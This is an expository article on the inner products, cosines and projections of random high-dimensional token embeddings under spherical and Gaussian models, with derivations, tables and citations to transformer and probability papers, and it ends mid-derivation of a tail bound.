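# Inner Products and Projections of Random High-Dimensional Tokens: Unit-Sphere and Gaussian Embeddings Compared

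## Tokens as vectors, and two ways to draw them at random

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and represents every token by a list of d numbers called its token vector, or embedding. The dimension d is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, which *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains from random weights, and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the main model in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Models compare tokens mostly through the inner product, a number that measures how far two vectors point the same way. For two vectors of length 1, it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the vectors are random and d is in the hundreds, it almost always stays in a narrow band around zero, whose width depends only on d. This is an instance of concentration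 of measure. Theorists of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, rely on it whenever they treat different tokens as nearly perpendicular.

### Length, inner product and what remains

Take two token vectors x and y with coordinates x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of x₁² + x₂² + …, over all d coordinates. The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing it by ‖x‖ alone gives the scalar projection of y along x, the signed length of y's component in the direction of x. Subtracting that component from y leaves the orthogonal remainder,

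y − (⟨x, y⟩ / ‖x‖²) x,

which is perpendicular to x.

For a three-dimensional example, let x = (2, 2, 1) and y = (3, 0, 4). Their lengths are √9 = 3 and √25 = 5, and their inner product is 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. The cosine is 10/15, or about 0.67, which gives an angle of about 48 degrees. The scalar projection of y along x is 10/3, while that of x along y is 10/5 = 2, so order matters for projections, though not for inner products or cosines. The component of y along x is (10/9)(2, 2, 1), and subtracting it from y leaves (7/9, −20/9, 26/9). The inner product of this remainder with x is (14 − 40 + 26)/9 = 0, so the two are orthogonal. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the component and the remainder, 100/9 and 125/9, add up to 25, the squared length of y.

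The two vectors in this example overlap a good deal. If their cosine were 0.036, which is typical of random vectors in 768 dimensions, subtracting the component of y along x would leave 99.9 percent of y's length.

### Where a transformer computes inner products

The best-known place is attention, the step in which each token of a passage collects information from the others. In the notation of Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, the model multiplies the collecting token x by a learned matrix Q and every token y in the passage by a learned matrix K, and the score of y is the inner product ⟨Qx, Ky⟩. The softmax function then turns the n scores s₁, …, sₙ into n positive weights that add up to 1:

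wⱼ = exp(βsⱼ) / (exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ)).

The output for x is the average of the tokens with these weights, multiplied by one more learned matrix. The factor β is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. A larger β makes the weights more uneven. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when β = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when β = 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between inner products.

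The model also uses inner products at its output. It holds an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the inner product of that vector with the model's final vector is the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. Theoretical work often skips the softmax and takes the token with the largest inner product, as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) does. Similarity search uses the same comparison outside the model. Software converts a query and a set of documents into vectors and ranks the documents by cosine. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models return vectors of length 1, as Geshkovski and colleagues point out, so the cosine of two such vectors equals their inner product.

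Some architectures compute the orthogonal remainder as well. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to the token's running vector, so the vector can grow from layer to layer. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) subtract the part of the output parallel to the running vector and use the remainder only to rotate that vector, so its length stays the same.

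### The spherical and the Gaussian model

In the spherical model, each token is drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. In the Gaussian model, each token's d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither model represents the meaning of words, so the vector for "cat" is no more likely to be close to the one for "dog" than to the one for "seventeen". Theorists still use these models for three reasons, some stronger than others.

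Token vectors are random at the start of training. Graphcore's *unit_scaling.Embedding*, a counterpart of PyTorch's embedding layer, fills its table of token vectors with independent normal numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, which is exactly the Gaussian model. GPT-2 starts from normal weights with standard deviation 0.02, which is the Gaussian model on a smaller scale. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that 0.02 is also the default in the Hugging Face library for the matrices inside the blocks of the models it studies. Training then moves the vectors, and how far they depart from the random model has to be measured. In a Llama model with 8,192 coordinates, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) found output embeddings of fairly even length (mean 1.52, standard deviation 0.23) but unevenly spread directions.

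The argument for using a sphere comes from normalisation layers. Transformers repeatedly rescale token vectors to control their size, now most commonly with RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives it length √d. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so its results lie on a sphere of the same radius inside the (d − 1)-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Zhang and colleagues show that this turns the sphere into an ellipsoid unless all the gains have the same absolute value. Gains typically start at 1, so the sphere is exact before training but generally not afterwards. Geshkovski and colleagues set all the gains to 1 and justify this with a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, whose gains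 average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008. That variation is under 2 percent, but they cite only one model. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) adopts the unit sphere on the same grounds.

But normalisation sets a token's length without changing its direction. Uniform and independent directions are a further assumption, which random weights do not guarantee beyond the first layer. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies RMS-normalised tokens that pass through a very deep transformer with random value matrices (the matrices that transform what attention collects). For two tokens, it proves that opposite points of the sphere can attract the pair with positive probability, depending on the dimension and the strength of the interaction. A pair that ends up there has a cosine of −1, far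 from the values near 0 that are typical of the random model in high dimensions.

The remaining reason is convenience. Many analyses of how transformers learn assume that token vectors are exactly orthogonal, or even one-hot (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), because this keeps the gradient calculations manageable, as *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) explains. But a space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. Random vectors are the natural compromise because they are nearly orthogonal and there can be far more than d of them. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) draws its embeddings this way. It adds that multiplying one by a suitably scaled random matrix gives another vector of length near 1, nearly orthogonal to all the rest, so a whole untrained layer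 remains tractable.

Some papers treat these approximate properties as exact. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes random, nearly orthogonal embeddings as a common technical assumption, but then models them as Gaussian vectors with length exactly 1 and inner products exactly 0. Gaussian vectors don't have these exact properties at any finite d. The error in any single pair is small, but a model may add up thousands of such errors, and then their exact size matters.

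### A Gaussian token is a length times a direction

The two models are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Up to a constant factor, the probability density of a Gaussian token at the point x is the product of the factors exp(−x₁²/2), exp(−x₂²/2) and so on. This product equals exp(−‖x‖²/2), which depends only on the length of x. Points at the same distance from the origin therefore have the same density, so a Gaussian token is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length.

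Any Gaussian token g thus splits into two independent parts, g = Ru, where R = ‖g‖ is a random length and u = g/‖g‖ is a uniform point on the unit sphere. Since u is a token of the spherical model, the standard way to generate a spherical token is to draw d normal numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form. For example, if the draws in three dimensions are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.9, the length is √2.5, about 1.58, and the spherical token is (0.32, −0.76, 0.57). Conversely, multiplying a spherical token by an independent random length with the distribution of R gives a token with exactly the Gaussian distribution.

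The cosine of two random tokens does not depend on their lengths, so it has exactly the same distribution in both models, in every dimension. This distribution has an exact formula. Inner products and scalar projections do depend on length, so their distributions differ between the models.

The coordinates of a Gaussian token are independent, but those of a token on the unit sphere are not, because their squares must add up to 1 and a large first coordinate leaves less for the others. Up to scale, the normal distribution centred at zero is the only distribution with independent coordinates that is unchanged by every rotation. This is why proofs about spherical tokens often begin by replacing them with normalised Gaussian ones.

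Engineers also use the split between a vector's length and its direction. Luo, Gu and Yao (2026), in *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens*, build a speech generator whose tokens have 768 coordinates and a fixed length. A predicted vector can be wrong in both length and direction. When every token has the same length, only the direction can be wrong, so the decoder has one fewer kind of error to tolerate.

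### The two models use different scales

A spherical token has length 1, while a Gaussian token is much longer. Luo and colleagues recall that its squared length has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 768, that is a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39. The length is then close to √768, or 27.7, so Gaussian tokens lie near the sphere of radius √d, far from the unit sphere.

The difference is larger for inner products, because they scale with the lengths of both vectors. For two Gaussian tokens, the inner product is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its root mean square is √d. For two tokens on the unit sphere, the root mean square is 1/√d. The ratio between these values is d, so at d = 768 they differ by a factor of 768. The table gives root-mean-square values at that dimension for the conventions in common use.

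| How the tokens are drawn | Length | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere of radius 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Uniform on the sphere of radius √d | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0.036 |
| Normal coordinates, variance 1 | near 27.7 | 27.7 | 0.036 |
| Normal coordinates, variance 1/d | near 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Normal coordinates, standard deviation 0.02 | near 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

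Vural and colleagues and *Birth of a Transformer* both use variance 1/d, so their "Gaussian embeddings" have inner products of the size found on the unit sphere. Their results are therefore not statements about standard Gaussian tokens. Token length also affects attention. If Q and K stay the same, making every token r times longer multiplies every score by r², which has the same effect on the softmax as multiplying β by r². The effect of a given β therefore depends on token length. For example, β = 1 on the sphere of radius √d has the same effect as β = d on the unit sphere.

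### Three meanings of "predictable"

The inner product of a particular pair of tokens cannot be predicted in either model, not even its sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Authors who call inner products of random tokens predictable may mean any of three things, and an argument that needs one of them to be true can fail if only another is.

The weakest claim is that the cosine is close to zero, meaning that the inner product is small compared with the product of the lengths. An inner product of 27.7 between two Gaussian tokens is small in this sense, because the product of their lengths is about 768. But a softmax with β = 1, given scores of 27.7 and 0, will put practically all the weight on the first.

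The cosine between two random tokens has a typical size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates, so using four times as many coordinates halves it. This is a stronger claim than saying the cosine is close to zero, because it gives the rate at which the overlap shrinks.

The strongest claim gives the whole distribution of the cosine, and so the probability of an exceptional pair. The cosine's typical size does not determine that probability, as one-hot tokens show. Suppose each token has its single 1 in a position chosen at random. Two such tokens are identical, with cosine 1, with probability 1/d, and are otherwise orthogonal, with cosine 0. The root mean square of the cosine is 1/√d, the same as in the spherical model. Yet at d = 512, one pair of one-hot tokens in 512 is identical, whereas the calculations of Luo and colleagues put the probability that two spherical tokens have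 a cosine above one half at about 1 in 2.4 × 10³³. A thousand one-hot tokens must therefore include duplicates, while a thousand spherical tokens will almost certainly include no two within 60 degrees of each other.

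## The angle between two random tokens

The chance of an exceptional pair, such as two spherical tokens within 60 degrees of each other, depends on the full distribution of their cosine. We can find this distribution with a symmetry argument and an area calculation. Let x and y be independent tokens from the spherical model, and let t be the cosine of the angle between them. Since x and y have length 1, t is also their inner product.

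### Fixing one token and measuring a thin band

Rotating x and y together does not change their inner product, and a uniform token is still uniform after a rotation. We can therefore rotate any x to (1, 0, …, 0) on the first axis, where the inner product is y₁, the first coordinate of y. Bignamini, Casini and Martinelli (2026) prove formally in *Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks* that the inner product of two independent uniform directions has the same distribution as a single coordinate of one of them. The remaining step is to find how much of the sphere lies at height t along one axis.

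At height t, the squares of the other d − 1 coordinates must add up to 1 − t². The points at that height therefore form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), like a circle of latitude on a globe. Its size is proportional to the radius to the power d − 2, which is (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). A thin band between the heights t and t + dt also has a width. Because the surface slopes, this width is larger than dt when measured along the surface, by a factor of 1/√(1 − t²). Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, multiply the size by the width to obtain the density of the cosine:

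f(t) = C (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1.

The constant C = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) makes the total probability 1. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large d, C is close to √(d/2π), or about 11 at d = 768.

Random tokens are nearly orthogonal because of the exponent. At t = 0.5, the radius of the latitude sphere is 87 percent of its radius at the equator. But in 768 dimensions the size of the latitude sphere is proportional to the 766th power of its radius, and 0.87 to that power is less than 10⁻⁴⁶. Almost all of the unit sphere's surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever token is the pole.

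*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Evolutionary and Ecological Processes* (2023) derives the density of the angle θ by slicing the sphere by angle instead of height. A band of fixed angular width needs no correction for slope, so the density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). This is the same distribution as the one for height, written in terms of θ.

### From two dimensions to hundreds

The shape of the density changes completely between low and high dimensions.

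| d | Density of the cosine | Shape | Standard deviation | Pairs within 10° of a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(π√(1 − t²)) | piled up at −1 and 1 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 3 | 1/2 | flat | 0.58 | 17% |
| 5 | (3/4)(1 − t²) | dome | 0.45 | 26% |
| 768 | about 11 (1 − t²)^382.5 | narrow bell | 0.036 | all but about 1 in 800,000 |

In the plane, every angle between 0 and 180 degrees is equally likely. The cosine changes slowly near both ends of that range, so its values cluster near 1 and −1. In three dimensions, circles of latitude shrink toward the poles, but the surface also slopes less steeply there, so a band of a given height is wider. These two effects cancel exactly, making every cosine equally likely. Half of a globe's surface therefore lies between 30° north and 30° south, where the cosine of the angle from the north pole is between −0.5 and 0.5. Everyday intuition about directions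 comes from this three-dimensional case, where a cosine of 0.9 is as likely as a cosine of 0.

The angle is distributed slightly differently from the cosine. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) note that its density has a single peak at 90 degrees in every dimension above two, and that the deviation from 90 degrees, multiplied by √(d − 2), is very close to normal from d = 5 onwards. The cosine also has a normal limit, because (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) is close to exp(−dt²/2) when d is large and t is small.

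### Mean, variance and the Beta form

Symmetry gives the mean and variance of t without integration. The tokens y and −y are equally likely, so the mean of t is 0. The squares of y's coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square has mean 1/d. Since t has the same distribution as y₁, its variance is 1/d. Integrating t² against the dome-shaped density for d = 5 also gives 1/5.

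For probabilities, it helps that the law is a Beta distribution in disguise, because statistical software includes that family. Beta(a, b) is the distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to s^(a−1)(1 − s)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If s = (t + 1)/2, then 1 − t² = 4s(1 − s), so the density of s is proportional to [s(1 − s)]^((d−3)/2). That gives the first of two equivalent statements:

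- (t + 1)/2 has the distribution Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2);
- t² has the distribution Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2).

The second follows from the substitution v = t², which turns the density into one proportional to v^(−1/2)(1 − v)^((d−3)/2). Squaring removes the sign of t, which is positive or negative with equal probability. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) start from the distribution of t², recover the density of |t| and use it to bound the probability of a large inner product. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact probability that |t| exceeds c as I(1 − c²; (d−1)/2, 1/2), where I is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta variable.

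Bignamini and colleagues' general formula for the moments gives 3/(d(d + 2)) for the mean of t⁴. A normal variable with variance 1/d would have 3/d², so large cosines are slightly rarer than they would be under a normal distribution. The squared overlap t² of a single pair is small, but its variance is 2(d − 1)/(d²(d + 2)), which makes its standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean.

As one-hot tokens showed, the variance of the inner product is not enough to identify the uniform distribution on the sphere, but the full density is. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, cite the converse result that if two independent draws from the same distribution on the sphere have an inner product with density f, that distribution must be uniform. They use this to train image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. Their method, PolarReg, sorts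 the cosines of all pairs in a batch and penalises their distance from the values predicted by f. In a batch of 256 random vectors with 64 coordinates, one duplicate makes the penalty 6.2 times larger but raises the mean squared cosine by only about 0.2 percent, so a check of the variance alone would almost certainly miss it.

### Length has no effect on the cosine

The cosine does not depend on length, so t has exactly the same distribution for Gaussian tokens as for unit-sphere tokens, at every d. The same is true for a pair with one token of each type, and for tokens whose length depends on their direction, as long as the directions are uniform and independent.

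Only one of the two vectors needs to be random, because the rotation argument works for any fixed x, including a trained vector or a sum of many others. *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (Iscen, Furon and colleagues, 2014) uses this to design a search index. It summarises a group of stored vectors by a single vector m and models an unrelated query as a uniformly random direction. The inner product of the query and m then has mean 0 and variance ‖m‖²/d for any fixed m. An inner product many standard deviations from 0 suggests that the query resembles something in the group. The argument requires x and y to be independent, so it doesn't apply if someone picks x because it lies close to y.

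Researchers who study language models use the same law as a baseline for chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* treats a cosine between text embeddings as significant when it is more than three standard deviations from zero, since over 99.7 percent of random pairs fall within that range. At d = 768 the threshold is 0.108. This is a sound test of whether two directions could be independent and uniform, but embeddings of unrelated texts may exceed the threshold because they share a common direction.

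*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the baseline in a much larger space, with one coordinate for each of a model's P trained parameters. The study compares a direction in that space with gradients on many test inputs, or probes. If the direction is uninformative, the cosine should have mean 0 and variance 1/P. This holds for both a uniform direction and a vector of random signs, because the variance depends only on the average squares and products of the coordinates. As a check, the study measured the cosines between one random sign vector and the probe gradients. They had a mean of 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95 percent interval from 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶, and a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶ across probes.

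That interval excludes zero, but this probably doesn't contradict the theory, because every probe uses the same sign vector. If the gradients are similar, their cosines with that vector tend to deviate from zero in the same direction, so averaging over probes doesn't cancel the deviations. The baseline describes a single comparison with a fresh random direction, and a thousand comparisons with the same direction may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

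### One pair in 768 and 4,096 dimensions

Near a right angle, a small change in the cosine corresponds to a change of the same size in the angle, measured in radians, so converting the standard deviation of t from radians to degrees gives the spread of the angle. The table applies the law to the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

| | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
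| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| The same as an angle | 2.1° | 0.9° |
| Range that holds 99.7% of angles | 83.8° to 96.2° | 87.3° to 92.7° |
| Mean share of squared length along the other token | 0.13% | 0.024% |
| Typical length of the orthogonal remainder | 99.93% | 99.99% |

About two thirds of pairs are therefore within 2 degrees of a right angle at d = 768, and about three quarters are within 1 degree at d = 4,096. Dimension matters far more for larger deviations. Roughly one pair in 64 is more than 5 degrees from a right angle at d = 768, but only about one in 40 million at d = 4,096.

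The distance between two tokens is just as predictable. For unit vectors its square is 2 − 2t, so it stays close to √2, or 1.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.026 at d = 768. The length of the sum x + y behaves the same way, since its square is 2 + 2t. Bignamini and colleagues begin with a version of this example, a random walk of two steps in high dimensions.

Subtracting from y its component along x leaves a remainder of length √(1 − t²). At d = 768, even when t is three standard deviations from zero, the remainder keeps 99.4 percent of y's length. The subtraction also changes y's direction by only as much as the angle between x and y differs from 90 degrees, typically about 2 degrees.

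The band picture gives the direction of the remainder too. At each height the points of the sphere form a complete smaller sphere, and y is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Hence

y = t x + √(1 − t²) z,

where z is a uniform unit vector perpendicular to x and independent of t. In other words, once the component along x is gone, the direction of what remains is that of a fresh random token in d − 1 dimensions. Knowing the overlap of x and y gives no information about z. Iscen and colleagues write a query in the same form when they model a near-copy of a stored vector, except that they fix the coefficient of x at a value near 1 instead of leaving it to chance.

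### Projection onto a subspace

Subtracting a random token's projection onto one other token removes almost none of its length, but the effect of many such subtractions adds up. By symmetry, the share of a random token's squared length that lies in a k-dimensional subspace, such as the span of k other tokens, has the same distribution as the share in its first k coordinates.

For a Gaussian token g, let A be the sum of the first k squared coordinates and B the sum of the other d − k. These are independent chi-squared variables, the standard name for sums of squares of independent standard normal numbers. *Wilkinson's bus* (2019) sets out the two resulting laws side by side. The squared length inside the subspace is chi-squared for a Gaussian token, and for a spherical token it has the distribution

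A / (A + B) ~ Beta(k/2, (d−k)/2).

*An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves this by changing variables from A and B to the share A/(A + B) and the total A + B. The joint density splits into two factors, one for each new variable, so the share is independent of the token's length. The captured share therefore follows the same law in both models, although the captured length does not. When k = 1, this is the law of t². *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) shows that the same law holds for a fixed vector and a random subspace.

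The mean share is k/d, since each of the k squared coordinates contributes 1/d on average. The variance follows from the independence of share and length. A chi-squared variable with k terms has mean k and variance 2k, so the mean of A² is k² + 2k, and likewise the mean of (A + B)² is d² + 2d. Since A is the share times A + B, and the two are independent, the mean squared share is the ratio k(k + 2)/(d(d + 2)). Subtracting the squared mean k²/d² leaves

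variance = 2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2)).

*Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* has an equivalent formula, for use with random quantum states.

At d = 768, a subspace of 64 dimensions captures 8.3 percent of the squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and a subspace of 384 dimensions captures 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation falls from 141 percent for a single direction to 17 percent for 64 dimensions and 5 percent for 384. The share becomes more predictable as the subspace grows, and random methods of dimension reduction rely on this.

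The same numbers apply to what is left of a token after repeated subtraction. Removing its projection onto the span of 384 other random tokens leaves about half of its squared length, or 71 percent of its length. Removing its projection onto the span of 768 leaves nothing, because those tokens almost surely span the whole space. We can therefore safely call two random tokens in 768 dimensions nearly orthogonal, but not a token and the span of several hundred others.

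Because the captured share varies so little, random projections can also fail to reveal that a set of vectors has lost dimensions. Das and Chaudhari found this weakness in SIGReg, a term in the training objective of the image-encoding method LeJEPA. SIGReg projects a batch of vectors onto random directions and checks whether each set of projections looks standard normal. If the vectors are Gaussian but occupy only 48 of 64 dimensions, with their total variance unchanged, their variance along a random direction is 64/48 times the share of that direction inside the occupied subspace. This variance has a mean of 1, the same as for a batch that uses all 64 dimensions, and a standard deviation of only 0.10. Estimating a variance of 1 from 256 vectors has an error of about 0.09, so the missing quarter of the dimensions is hard to detect. When Das and Chaudhari optimised batches to pass the test,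 all those confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90 percent of those confined to 32. Adding more random directions did not help, but using larger batches did.

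## What random lengths add: Gaussian tokens compared with tokens on the sphere

The cosine of two random tokens has the same distribution in both models, so any difference between Gaussian and spherical tokens comes from their lengths. In several hundred dimensions those lengths vary little, and once we rescale the two models to match, their inner products are nearly the same for most pairs. The probabilities of very large inner products still differ, and some averages depend almost entirely on those large values.

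### The spread of the length does not grow with d

The squared length of a Gaussian token is the sum g₁² + g₂² + … over all d coordinates. Write E for the average over random draws. A standard normal g has E[g²] = 1 and E[g⁴] = 3, so the variance of g² is 3 − 1 = 2. The d terms are independent, so the squared length has mean d and variance 2d.

The standard deviation of a Gaussian token's squared length is √(2d), which grows with d, but the standard deviation of the length itself does not. When the length is close to √d, a change of Δ in the squared length changes the length by about Δ/(2√d). Substituting √(2d) for Δ gives a standard deviation of about 1/√2, or 0.71, which does not depend on d.

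| d | Mean length | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 52% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.70 | 23% |
| 768 | 27.70 | 0.71 | 2.6% |
| 4,096 | 64.00 | 0.71 | 1.1% |

At d = 768, about 99.7 percent of Gaussian tokens have lengths between 25.6 and 29.8. A standard bound covers larger deviations. For any w ≥ 1, the length differs from √d by more than w with probability at most 2 exp(−Cw²), where C is a constant that does not depend on d. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound.

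They need it because they study how much memory a program needs to approximate attention when tokens arrive one at a time, and their setting allows only vectors of length at most r. Gaussian vectors have no maximum length, so the vectors are drawn with a typical length of r/2. If d is much larger than the logarithm of the number of vectors, then with probability 0.99 none of them is longer than r. At d = 768, the chance that a given Gaussian vector is longer than r, twice the typical length, is below 10⁻²⁶⁹.

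### With one token fixed, the other gives an exact normal

When x is fixed and only y is random, the inner product is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, where each term xᵢyᵢ is a standard normal variable multiplied by a fixed number and is therefore normal with variance xᵢ². The terms are independent, so their sum is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, ‖x‖². Dividing by ‖x‖ gives the scalar projection of y along x, which is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

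This result is exact in every dimension and holds for any x independent of y, including a trained or one-hot vector. The scalar projection of one spherical token onto another is their cosine, which is far from normal in low dimensions.

Now let x be random as well. The projection has the same distribution whatever x is, so it is independent of x, and the inner product is a product of two independent factors:

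⟨x, y⟩ = ‖x‖ Z, where Z is standard normal.

For Gaussian tokens x and y, the inner product x·y has variance d, the mean of ‖x‖². The projections of x along y and of y along x are both standard normal, but they aren't independent. They equal x·y divided by ‖y‖ and by ‖x‖ respectively, so they have the same sign and at d = 768 typically differ by less than 4 percent.

Statisticians call the distribution of ‖x‖Z a variance-gamma distribution. They have studied products of normal variables since 1936, but as Gaunt (2018) recounts in *A note on the distribution of the product of zero mean correlated…*, an explicit density for the correlated case appeared only in 2016. Gaunt obtains it in a few lines. If the variables have variance 1 and correlation ρ, a sum of their products has the same distribution as ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·√S·T, where S is chi-squared and T is an independent standard normal variable.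 For two independent tokens ρ is 0, which leaves √S·T, the length times the projection. For independent Gaussian tokens, *Counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem for triplewise independent random variables* (2021) gives the density at v as

(|v|/2)^((d−1)/2) K(|v|) / (√π Γ(d/2)),

where K is the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order (d−1)/2. In two dimensions this reduces to ½ exp(−|v|), the Laplace distribution, which *The Variance-Gamma Distribution* (2023) lists among the special cases. In four dimensions it is ¼(1 + |v|) exp(−|v|). Both curves have their peak at zero, even in the plane, where cosines cluster at the two extremes, because a short token makes the inner product small at any angle.

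### The same typical size after rescaling

In a mixed pair, with x on the unit sphere and y Gaussian, the inner product is exactly standard normal because ‖x‖ = 1. The table gives the root-mean-square inner product and the kurtosis for all three kinds of pair. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any normal variable and larger when extreme values are more common.

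| Pair | Typical inner product | At d = 768 | Kurtosis | Typical value with every length set to 1 | Kurtosis with every length set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and sphere | 1/√d | 0.036 | 2.992 | 0.036 | 2.992 |
| Sphere and Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.036 | 2.992 |
| Gaussian and Gaussian | √d | 27.7 | 3.008 | 0.036 | 2.992 |

Dividing each token by its own length sets every length to 1 and gives all three rows the same distribution. Dividing every Gaussian token by the constant √d, as in the convention with variance 1/d, gives the same typical value, but the lengths still vary by 2.6 percent and the kurtosis stays at 3.008.

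The two kurtosis values lie almost equally far from 3, on opposite sides, and the same pattern holds for all even powers. Chen and colleagues compute the mean of the cosine to the power 2m as the product of (2l + 1)/(d + 2l) over l = 0, 1, …, m − 1. For two Gaussian tokens, multiplying the moments of ‖x‖ and Z gives the product of (2l + 1)(d + 2l) over the same l. In units of the typical value, each factor 2l + 1 of the normal distribution is multiplied by d/(d + 2l) on the sphere and by (d + 2l)/d for Gaussian tokens. These corrections are negligible when l is far below d, so the two models differ noticeably only in very high powers, which reflect very rare pairs.

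Random lengths have a more noticeable effect when the tokens are related. Suppose each coordinate of y has correlation ρ with the same coordinate of x, so that y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) w for an independent Gaussian token w. Gaunt's theorem covers this case. The inner product has mean ρd and, by the formula in *Malliavin-Stein method for Variance-Gamma approximation on Wiener space* (2014), variance d(1 + ρ²). At d = 768 and ρ = 0.5, the mean is 384 and the standard deviation is 31, or 8 percent of the mean. The cosine of the same pair has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.027, or 5 percent of the mean. It varies less because normalising the tokens removes the variation due to their lengths. When a token is paired with itself, the cosine is always 1, but the inner product, ‖x‖², still has a standard deviation of 39.

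### Where the two models part

For unrelated tokens, random lengths noticeably change the distribution of the inner product only far out in the tails. The next table gives the probability that the absolute inner product exceeds various multiples of its typical value at d = 768.

| Multiple of the typical value | Sphere and sphere | Sphere and Gaussian | Gaussian and Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.265% | 0.270% | 0.275% |
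| 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 13.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 27.7 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁸ |

At three times the typical value the models differ by 4 percent, and at six times by a factor of about two. At 13.9 times, which on the sphere means a cosine of one half, they differ by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Two Gaussian tokens reach that point when their inner product is 384, which doesn't require a cosine of one half. Among the pairs that reach it, the typical length is about 30.4 instead of 27.7, and the typical cosine is about 0.41. The extra length makes up for the lower cosine, and this combination is far more probable than a cosine of one half at ordinary length. Spherical tokens cannot exceed 27.7 times the typical value, which they reach only when they are identical or opposite, but Gaussian tokens have no such limit because they can always be longer.

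### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential tails

A random quantity has sub-Gaussian tails if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−ct²) for some positive constant c, and sub-exponential tails if the guarantee is only exp(−ct). Liu and Rácz (2021) prove a bound of each kind in *A probabilistic view of latent space graphs and phase transitions*, which studies random networks where every node has a hidden vector and two nodes are more likely to be linked if the inner product of their vectors is large.

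The tail bound for Gaussian pairs uses the moment generating function, which is the mean of exp(sX) as a function of s. For any positive s, X exceeds t exactly when exp(sX) exceeds exp(st). A positive quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the probability that X exceeds t is at most exp(−st) E[exp(sX)].

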